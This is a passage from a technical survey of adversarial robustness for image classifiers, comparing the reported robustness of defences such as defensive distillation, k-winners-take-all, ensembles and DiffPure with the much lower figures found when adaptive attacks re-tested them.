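3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to learn from the probabilities which classes resemble each other, and so to overfit the training images less. They attacked 100 images from each dataset with JSMA, targeting each of the nine wrong classes and changing at most 112 input values. On MNIST, the attack produced the target class in 95.89% of attempts on the ordinary network, 1.34% after distillation at temperature 20 and 0.45% at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.89%, 18.23% and 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less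 than 1.4 percentage points.

They also found that the gradients had practically disappeared. At temperature 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues interpreted this as smoothness. They had shown mathematically that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input, but only if the logits are fixed, and training changes them. The network learns logits about T times as large, so that its answers are still confident after the division by T. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation at temperature 100 raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482.

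Suppose a two-class network trained at temperature 20 classifies an image correctly, with the correct logit ahead by 5 after division by 20. At that temperature, the wrong class has a probability of 0.67%, which gives an attacker a usable gradient. At test time the logits are not divided, so the gap is 100 and the wrong class has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of the softmax output is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the slope of the logit gap. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0.

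The distance to the boundary is the same as before. If a perturbation within the budget takes the scaled gap from 5 to −1, it takes the unscaled gap from 100 to −20. The label flips at either temperature, because dividing both logits by 20 does not change which is larger. Distillation has masked the gradient, and the attacker can restore it by dividing the logits by T.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did this on MNIST. With the division and a slightly different rule for choosing pixels, JSMA reached its target on 96.4% of the images by changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. (They had tuned it for the distilled network, so this doesn't mean that distillation made matters worse.)

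Their stronger attacks, which work on the logits directly, succeeded on every image in both datasets. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average l2 change needed to reach a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the average l-infinity change rose from 0.013 to 0.023, though 0.023 is still below the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The temperature did not matter, since between 1 and 100 its correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST was −0.05.

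Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that it still stopped the method after they divided the logits, and they could not explain why. But *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple targeted gradient-sign attack gets past distillation, so this resistance is not general.

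Other changes to training can inflate the logits too. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss gives each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and trains the network to place every image near its class's point. The network then picks the class with the nearest point. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 24% under standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that its largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of distillation. Dividing the logits lowered the accuracy only to 18%. They then attacked without softmax, minimising the distance to each wrong class's point in turn, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

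### Activation functions that break the gradient

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy the gradient, which distillation had hidden by accident. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, and asked whether a network could make them hard to find instead.

The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. K-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose a layer produces (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, 0.1) and the next layer multiplies these values by (1, 3, −3, 1) and adds them up. With k = 2, only 0.9 and 0.50 remain, and the sum is 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4. Then a tiny change to the input swaps the middle two values, giving (0.9, 0.49, 0.50, 0.1). The third value is now kept instead of the second, and the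 sum drops to 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. With ReLU, the same change would only move the sum from 1.03 to 0.97.

In a wide layer such jumps are so dense that almost any small step in the input crosses one. The gradient describes only the small region between jumps, not what lies beyond it. Training still works because the jumps are sparse when the weights change instead of the input. Xiao and colleagues also thought the defence was safe from backward pass differentiable approximation, which replaces a troublesome step with a smooth one, because an attacker would have to replace every activation layer and the errors would build up from layer to layer.

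Xiao and colleagues reported better results than with ReLU under every white-box attack they tried. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they claimed accuracies of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these to 0% and 0.16%. They estimated the slope across many jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, so they didn't need a smooth replacement for the activation function. Xiao and colleagues' attacks had used at most 40 steps and no averaging, and their black-box test had relied on transfer attacks, which are often weak.

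The second result is more damaging. Adversarial training with an ordinary activation function typically leaves accuracy under attack above 40%, so the new function removed nearly all the benefit of that training. This is probably because the attack used in training could not follow the broken gradients either, so the network learned from weak adversarial examples. The jumps can also create new adversarial examples. In the calculation above, a shift of 0.01 in two values changed the sign of the sum.

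Nayebi and Ganguli's defence uses saturating units, modelled on the strongly non-linear responses of biological neurons. The output of these units levels off when the input is large. The sigmoid function, for instance, has a slope of 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at an input of 20, where 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to 1, so the slope computed from it is 0. Akhtar and Mian report that Brendel and Bethge found attacks on this defence had failed only because of such numerical limits. The attacks worked again once Brendel and Bethge stabilised the calculation.

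DeepCloak masks the features that differ most between clean and attacked images, without changing the activation functions. Its weakness is that it selects these features using images from a particular attack. An attacker who knows the mask can compute the gradient through the masked network and will then change the features that remain. Akhtar and Mian do not describe a test against such an attacker.

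### Ensembles trained to disagree

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. If its members have different weaknesses, the argument goes, a perturbation that fools one will not fool the rest.

In a simple case, an ensemble is more robust than its members. Suppose a second classifier with weights (−1, 2) is added to the example classifier with weights (2, −1). Both give the input (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.5, and an attacker can flip either of them with a budget of 0.17. The average of the two scores has weights (0.5, 0.5), and flipping it takes a budget of 0.5. The budget is larger because the members' gradients partly cancel, so the step that lowers one member's score most raises the other's.

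*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) uses a training loss that encourages the members of an ensemble to rank the wrong classes differently while all ranking the correct class first. This should make adversarial examples transfer less well between members. But an attacker with the weights can attack all members at once by lowering the probability of the correct class in each. The attack succeeds if the ensemble as a whole gets the label wrong, regardless of which wrong class each member ranks highest.

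Tramèr and colleagues re-tested this defence and two other ensembles on CIFAR-10:

| Ensemble | How the members differ | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity-promoting training | Ranking of the wrong classes | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 | The attack stopped too early |
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns its own division of the classes into two groups | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Under 5% at ε = 0.031 | Unstable arithmetic masked the gradient |
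| EMPIR | Numerical precision of weights and activations | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | The attack was too weak |

The first ensemble did not mask gradients. Its designers had attacked it with ten steps of PGD, each one tenth of the perturbation budget. With these settings, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. PGD's random start may put a pixel at the opposite edge from the one it needs to reach, and ten steps then take it no further than its original value. This probably explains why the same attack did better without a random start in the published results, which Tramèr and colleagues had noticed as odd.

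Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three restarts to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean one, succeeded on the remaining images. The original results also contained a warning sign, because at ε = 0.02 the ensemble seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%.

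An ensemble can use error-correcting codes, where each class has a code of zeros and ones and each member of the ensemble predicts one digit. The ensemble chooses the class whose code is nearest to the predictions, so a few wrong digits should not change its choice. Its designers reported almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where it should have been zero, yet they saw the decline in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking.

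The cause was that the code lost the gradient to rounding when it squeezed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, applied softmax and took logarithms again. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, which brought accuracy below 20%. Aiming the attack at each wrong class with five restarts brought it below 5%.

EMPIR combines one full-precision network with two that use only 2 or 4 bits for their weights and activations, and classifies by majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average with 100 steps of PGD. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy to almost zero, although they had expected to need a better attack because fooling two of the three networks is enough to decide the vote.

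### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan revived several of these ideas within a single network in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with noise and other random changes. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions.

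CrossMax is meant to prevent one badly fooled layer from outvoting the rest. Suppose three layers produce these logits for a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The plain averages are 3 for cat and 12 for dog, so the fooled layer changes the label to dog. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's row, then subtracts the highest resulting value in each class's column from that column. It then takes, for example, the second-highest value for each class. This gives 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for ship, so the label is correctly cat.

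The defence looked promising. It needed no adversarial training and only one pass through the network, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was high. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, measured with AutoAttack. When they optimised a blank image for a class such as "cat", the result had cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often show the same behaviour, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

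Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and found severe gradient masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices constant. To test the original attack without needing to know the right one, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases.

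CrossMax adds to the problem because each class's final score depends on only a few of the logits. A small change to the input can change which ones, and the gradient then points elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on a copy of the network that used the plain average, and transferred them to the real one. They improved the attack step by step:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
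|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the resulting error of a few points. The attack used only known techniques. Some robustness seems to remain, since an ordinary network usually falls to 0% at this budget, but much less than adversarial training provides. The cat-like images turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, because gradients that make sense to people are common in robust networks but can also occur in networks that are not robust.

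Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained their highest figures with larger networks, longer training and, in some cases, adversarial training. They had not released those networks, so the re-evaluation does not cover them. The first version of the re-evaluation was wrong because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

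They write that if the defence had worked, it would have been a fourth approach to robustness, alongside adversarial training and two approaches with mathematical guarantees.

### Additions to adversarial training

Designers often combine a change to the network with adversarial training and report that the combination works better than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations, including one that uses k-winners-take-all, are less robust than adversarial training alone. A fair test therefore compares the combination with an adversarially trained network that lacks the change, using an attack strong enough for both.

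The choice of architecture passes this test best. It doesn't have to hide anything from the attacker, and AutoAttack can usually compute the gradients easily. The clearest example is from Bartoldson and colleagues, who gained almost a percentage point by using a smaller network with the same training budget. The higher scores of the redesigned WideResNet and of Wu and colleagues' vision transformer are harder to credit to architecture alone, because other things changed too.

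Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function can help adversarial training by making gradients more useful to an attacker, whereas k-winners-take-all is meant to make them less useful. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. The slope of a smooth function with a similar shape changes gradually, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to the loss nearby, and the attack used in training can find stronger adversarial examples. Because the network is easier to attack using gradients, its measured accuracy under attack is less likely to be overstated.

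*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies an adversarially trained network by inserting an operator before every activation function. For each channel, meaning one type of feature that the layer computes across the image, the defender measures the mean and standard deviation over the training set. The operator replaces every value within α standard deviations of the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2, then any value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2.

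Values close to the mean are common and carry little information about a particular image, but an attacker can shift thousands of them slightly so that the effects add up. The operator cancels those shifts unless they push a value out of the band. A larger α cancels more shifts but eventually removes information that the network needs for clean images.

The gain is small but useful. Robust accuracy rises by about 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy almost unchanged, and exceeds the previous record on ImageNet by about 2.6 points.

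These figures come from AutoAttack, and no independent adaptive attack on MeanSparse seems to have been published. One would be worthwhile, because the operator resembles the rounding step that defeated gradient attacks in the two-input example: its slope is zero inside the band, and its output jumps at the edges. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, which gives some protection against overestimating robustness. An adaptive attacker would also try computing gradients as if the operator were the identity function, and might average over nearby points to smooth out the jumps. Most of the network's robustness would probably remain, since it comes from adversarial training, but even a slightly better attack could eliminate the 1.6-point lead.

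## Cleaning the input: fixed transformations and added purifying networks

A defender who cannot or does not want to retrain a classifier can clean each image before classifying it. Such a defence computes f(g(x)), where g alters the input x and the unchanged classifier f labels the result.

Akhtar and Mian divide these defences by what g is. JPEG compression and random resizing are fixed recipes with no learned weights, so they count as modified input. A purifier is a trained model in front of the classifier, so it counts as an augmented network. The difference matters to the defender, who needs images and computing power to train a purifier. An attacker who knows the defence can treat both alike, because the chain rule gives the gradient of the combined system:

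∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇L, with ∇L evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

The Jacobian J_g(x) lists how much each output value of g changes with each input value. Rounding and random draws make it uninformative, and computing it for a large purifier takes a lot of computation. In either case, harmful changes to the input may still get through g.

### Fixed transformations

JPEG compression converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds each one to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for fine detail. With a step of 16, for example, a coefficient of 37 becomes 32. A perturbation that raises the coefficient to 39 has no effect, because 39 also becomes 32, but one that raises it to 41 changes the result to 48, so compression turns a change of 4 into a change of 16. An attacker who knows the steps can push coefficients across the rounding thresholds,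 or alter the coarse features of the image, which compression largely preserves.

Dziugaite and colleagues found that compression recovered much of the accuracy lost to the fast gradient sign method, but concluded that it was far from an effective defence on its own. Shin and Song later made adversarial examples that remain adversarial after compression.

Guo and colleagues also tried rebuilding the image. Total variation minimisation keeps a small random selection of pixels and finds the image that agrees with them and has the least difference between neighbouring pixels. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of clean images. The output contains none of the attacker's pixels, although the attacker still influences which patches are selected. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the classifier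 but not the transformation, and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

Xie and colleagues enlarge a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 and place it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. There are 12,528 ways to do this, but a perturbation that fools the network on a few dozen of them usually fools it on most of the others.

Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both groups' defences to 0% by averaging gradients over random draws and, where necessary, replacing g with the identity function when computing the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this crude replacement works because blurring filters and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, which makes them close to the identity.

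Combining a transformation with adversarial training does not necessarily help either. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training with and without total variation minimisation on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at 8/255. Adversarial training alone gave 58.39% accuracy on clean images and 15.42% under a 50-step adaptive attack. Adding total variation minimisation raised clean accuracy to 66.17% but lowered accuracy under the same attack to 4.49%.

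All these methods involve a trade-off between removing the perturbation and keeping detail that the classifier needs. Heavy compression removes more of both, while light compression leaves too much of the perturbation in place. The defence removes detail from every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

### Cleaning only the suspicious images

One way to reduce the damage from cleaning is to use the cleaned image only when a detector has found a perturbation. The Perturbation Rectifying Network does this for universal perturbations, each of which works on almost any image. The defender computes several of these perturbations and trains the rectifying layers on images that contain them. The detector can recognise an attack because the rectifying layers change a perturbed image differently from a clean one.

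Akhtar and colleagues reported success rates of up to 97.5% against patterns that the network had not seen in training, but these patterns were designed to fool the classifier without its defences. An adaptive attacker would compute a new pattern that accounts for both the rectifying layers and the detector, and no test of such an attack seems to have been published.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, also clean only the inputs a detector has flagged, but without training anything. They attack the flagged image again, lowering the classifier's confidence in its current label until the label changes. In the two-input example from the first section, the adversarial example (0.2, 0.5) has a score of −0.1, so its label is −1. A small change that raises the score above zero restores the correct label. The same procedure would give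 the clean input (0.5, 0.2) a wrong label, so the method depends entirely on the detector's accuracy.

With more than two classes, the method also relies on the original class being the nearest alternative, which is likely when the attacker makes the smallest change that works. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that examples far from the boundary are harder to correct. An attacker can deliberately produce such examples by requiring a margin, as the Carlini-Wagner attack allows.

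### MagNet and Defense-GAN

MagNet and Defense-GAN learn what clean images look like, so neither needs adversarial examples for training. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on clean images rebuilds similar images well and unusual ones badly.

MagNet's detector rejects an image if the rebuilt version is too far from the original, or if the classifier's output probabilities for the two versions differ too much. If the image passes, the reformer hands the rebuilt version to the classifier. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation that is small enough to pass the detector but still has an effect after rebuilding.

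MagNet trains several autoencoders and chooses among them at random, so that an attacker does not know which one is in use. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier whichever of these autoencoders processed the input. The resulting adversarial examples also fooled MagNet, with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

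Defense-GAN uses the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives the image G(z) to the classifier in place of x. A generator trained only on clean images should be unable to reproduce the perturbation.

The argument fails if some of the generator's own pictures are adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found such pictures for MNIST, so in principle the defence offers no protection. In practice, the search often returned a different picture from the one they intended, and their attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness came from an imperfect search, which is a poor basis for a defence.

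Generators of this kind also tend to miss some of the variety in their training images. The closest picture they can produce to a given input may then show something else, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave this as one reason purifiers had fallen behind adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, they proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead.

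### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure does not require a specially trained purifier. Any diffusion model for the right kind of image will do, and the classifier stays as it is. The defence has four steps:

1. Choose a noise time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues used 0.1.
2. Shrink the image slightly and add random noise ε: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The number α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as t* increases.
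3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Classify the result.

With the usual noise schedule and t* = 0.1, √α is about 0.95, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker has changed each value by at most 8, which multiplying by √α reduces to 7.6. The noise almost completely hides the perturbation in any single pixel.

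The added noise alone cannot erase a perturbation coordinated across the whole image, so the denoising has to remove it. An attack that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values moves the image a distance of 7.6 × √3,072, or about 420. The noise has a standard deviation of only 41 in the direction of that move, so the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are about ten standard deviations apart.

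Nie and colleagues support their method with two theorems. One proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. It does not say how close they are at t* = 0.1. The other limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + C₁ · √(e²ᵞ − 1) + C₂ · γ

Here γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The limit includes the full length of the perturbation, and the other two terms only add to it. The theorem therefore shows that adding noise raises the limit, but it does not show any benefit from the noise.

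Researchers have to find the best noise time, t*, by experiment. As t* rises, clean accuracy falls steadily, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the best value was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) also reports that a moderate amount of noise works best.

In the original evaluation, on 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Its clean accuracy of 89.02% was also higher.

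DiffPure seemed to have an even greater advantage against unfamiliar attacks, because it doesn't depend on a particular norm. With a ResNet-50 classifier, it had 70.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, 70.9% under l2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under attacks that bend the image slightly, compared with 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% for a network trained against l-infinity attacks.

Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure takes too long for real-time use, and that it cannot correct colour changes because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

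### Wrong gradients

To compute a gradient, a program normally stores every intermediate result. DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times for each image, so these results do not fit in memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids storing them by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction. This would give the exact gradient if both equations were solved exactly, but a computer solves them in finite steps, and the resulting errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

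*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with gradients computed through a shorter purification process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fits in memory. The attacker then uses these gradients to attack the full process. Under PGD with averaging over random draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process.

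The choice of attack also mattered. With the same shortcut, AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD. AutoAttack's standard version was poorly suited to a random defence. Approximating the purifier with the identity function produced an even weaker attack, which left 81.45%. That approximation works for JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

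The weak attack had also hidden the flaw in a supposed improvement. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers each denoising step towards the input image so that the result keeps its content. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity, the squared difference between pixels and SSIM, which compares local structure:

| Steering in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Purifier replaced by the identity | Gradient through the purifier |
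|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under the weak attack, steering seems to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness. The stronger attack shows the same trade-off as with compression, in which a purifier that stays closer to its input also preserves more of the perturbation.

Lee and Kim improved on DiffPure by purifying each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combining ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy to 55.82%, ten points below that of an adversarially trained network of the same design. Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, as Nie and colleagues had recommended, did not help either. One such network had a robust accuracy of 69.03% by itself and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier with t* = 0.1.

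Later tests computed the gradient through the full process by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the others. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure with this method. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports 48.05% with only ten attack steps. Three separate implementations agree closely, which suggests that DiffPure's accuracy is a little under 50% when an attacked image is purified and classified once.

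Kassis and colleagues also found errors in earlier programs of this kind. In some, rounding probably caused the recalculation to call the diffusion model at slightly different noise times from the original run. Others left out the gradient that passes through the steering.

That omission inflated the reported robustness of MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generation. Its reported robust accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% with the missing gradient restored, even when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

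### One lucky draw

DiffPure adds different noise each time, so the same attacked image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most early evaluations purified the final attacked image only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly.

If the classifier mislabels an attacked image on 10% of runs, a single test has a 90% chance of recording the image as robust. An attacker with ten attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the defender instead purifies ten copies and takes the most common label, the result is wrong about 0.2% of the time, even counting ties as errors. A single run therefore gives little information about how dangerous repeated attempts are or how much a vote would help.

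Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images with correct gradients. Its robust accuracy was 17.19% when the attacker needed only one wrong label in ten purifications, and 39.45% with a majority vote. The first test is harsh because the attack tries ten purifications after each of its 100 steps and stops at the first success, so an image may face up to 1,000 random draws. That test is appropriate for a spam filter that anyone can query freely, but the majority vote is a better basis for comparison with an adversarially trained network, which has no randomness to exploit.

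Researchers disagree about whether diffusion purifiers require a special attack. *DiffAttack* adds a loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images away from their normal path. In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to attack, because they argue that ordinary averaging mixes useful gradients with misleading ones. Kassis and colleagues repeated both attacks with corrected gradients and found that the correction made far more difference than either refinement. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, *DiffAttack* did no better than the ordinary attack, and *DiffHammer* fooled the defence on three more of the 256 images.

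Kassis and colleagues explain this by proving that such an attack steers the diffusion model itself into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. This refutes the idea that the purifier always returns a natural, harmless image. The theorem does not give the attack's success rate within a given budget, so the experiments are still the main evidence.

Much of the robustness that remains seems to come from randomness. In Nie and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they used the same diffusion model without random noise in the denoising steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that randomness matters more than removing perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly reports that purifiers rarely restore the clean image and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

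The table compares the original results for the main purifiers with later ones. A dash means that no such figure seems to exist.

| Purifier | Test | Reported | Re-measured | Re-measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Rectifying Network | Universal perturbations | Up to 97.5% | – | – |
| MagNet | Attacks with small changes | 94% | Defeated with slightly larger changes | Carlini and Wagner |
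| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Over 90% | 55% | Athalye and colleagues |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, one run | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, majority of ten | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| DiffPure, majority of eight | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.39% (one run) | 29.69% | Kassis and colleagues |
| MimicDiffusion, majority of 128 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.67% (one run) | 25.78% | Kassis and colleagues |

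### Smooth changes outside the usual budget

Even a majority vote fails against a different kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that noise easily masks changes that vary from pixel to pixel, but not smooth changes that affect whole areas. Their attack passes the image through a series of filters whose weights it adjusts separately for each pixel. It limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look according to a neural network, instead of a norm. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy under a majority vote to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

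These figures are not comparable with those for 8/255, because a smooth change can look minor and still exceed that budget. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.78%, so adversarial training does not solve the problem either. The attack still undermines DiffPure's most attractive claim, that it protects against unanticipated attacks.

Papers on newer purifiers have begun to include tests against this attack. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy under it for a DiffPure variant and for a purifier that removes the noise in one step. The paper also reports that its own method, which optimises the purified image with the help of a diffusion model, remains substantially more robust. No outside group seems to have tested that claim, and the history of DiffPure is a good reason to wait for such a test before accepting it.

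### Protection against transferred attacks only

Some designers no longer claim to stop an attacker who knows the defence. Liu and colleagues, for example, propose their purifier, MAPE, only as a defence against transfer attacks from substitute models.

MAPE places a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, in front of the classifier. The U-Net estimates the perturbation, and the defence subtracts this estimate from the input. In training, the adversarial examples come from ten classifiers. After each batch, the algorithm picks the next classifier at random, favouring those whose outputs differ most from the current one's and those it has used least. This variety is meant to prepare the purifier for adversarial examples from substitute classifiers not used in training.

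The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. These are Liu and colleagues' figures for Mini-ImageNet at 8/255, with ranges over several attacks:

| Attacker | No defence | Adversarial training | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.37% | 58.39% | 74.86% |
| Uses another convolutional network as substitute | 0.4–17.6% | 55.6–57.3% | 68.8–75.3% |
| Trains a copy of the classifier and its defence | 1.1–13.4% | 29.0–32.3% | 51.3–63.6% |
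| Knows all the weights, one-step attack | 11.69% | 21.37% | 21.98% |
| Knows all the weights, many-step attacks | 0.01–0.03% | 15.4–16.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

Liu and colleagues admit that MAPE fails against adaptive attacks, a weakness they call "a common problem associated with black-box defense methods". Knowing this helps defenders avoid using MAPE where they expect such attacks.

MAPE has limits, but it lowers clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 18 for adversarial training in the same test. It also works with classifiers that were not used in its training. It takes roughly 9 milliseconds per image, which avoids the long delays of diffusion purifiers.

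MAPE was tested on a narrower range of attacks than the phrase "unknown types" suggests. Its training uses PGD and a related attack that transforms the image at random. The main test includes the Basic Iterative Method, which is closely related to PGD, and other gradient-sign methods. An attacker who can query the system doesn't need any of these methods. Liu and colleagues leave query-based attacks out of their tests because they consider transfer attacks harder to detect and easier to carry out.

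This kind of defence is worth using where attackers cannot obtain the weights or submit many queries, and mostly reuse perturbations made for other models. A private image-sorting system might meet these conditions, but a public upload filter usually does not, because anyone can keep changing an image until it passes. Keeping the weights secret also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who knew only the design and the training data trained a copy from scratch and reduced MAPE's accuracy by up to 24 points.

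## Detecting and rejecting attacked inputs

Purifiers lost much of their reported accuracy because perturbations are hard to remove. Many researchers expected detection to be easier, because a detector only has to identify an altered image and can then reject it without finding the right label. Akhtar and Mian list some detectors under modified networks and others under add-ons.

### Detection rates, false alarms and base rates

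A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag every input beyond some threshold, so a stricter threshold raises both rates.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On a test set of 100 clean and 100 attacked images, a detector that flags 20 attacked images and no clean ones is right in 120 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 60%. A detector that flags all the attacked images and 80 of the clean ones has the same accuracy. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that 60% accuracy can be very useful if there are no false alarms, but worthless if there are many. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

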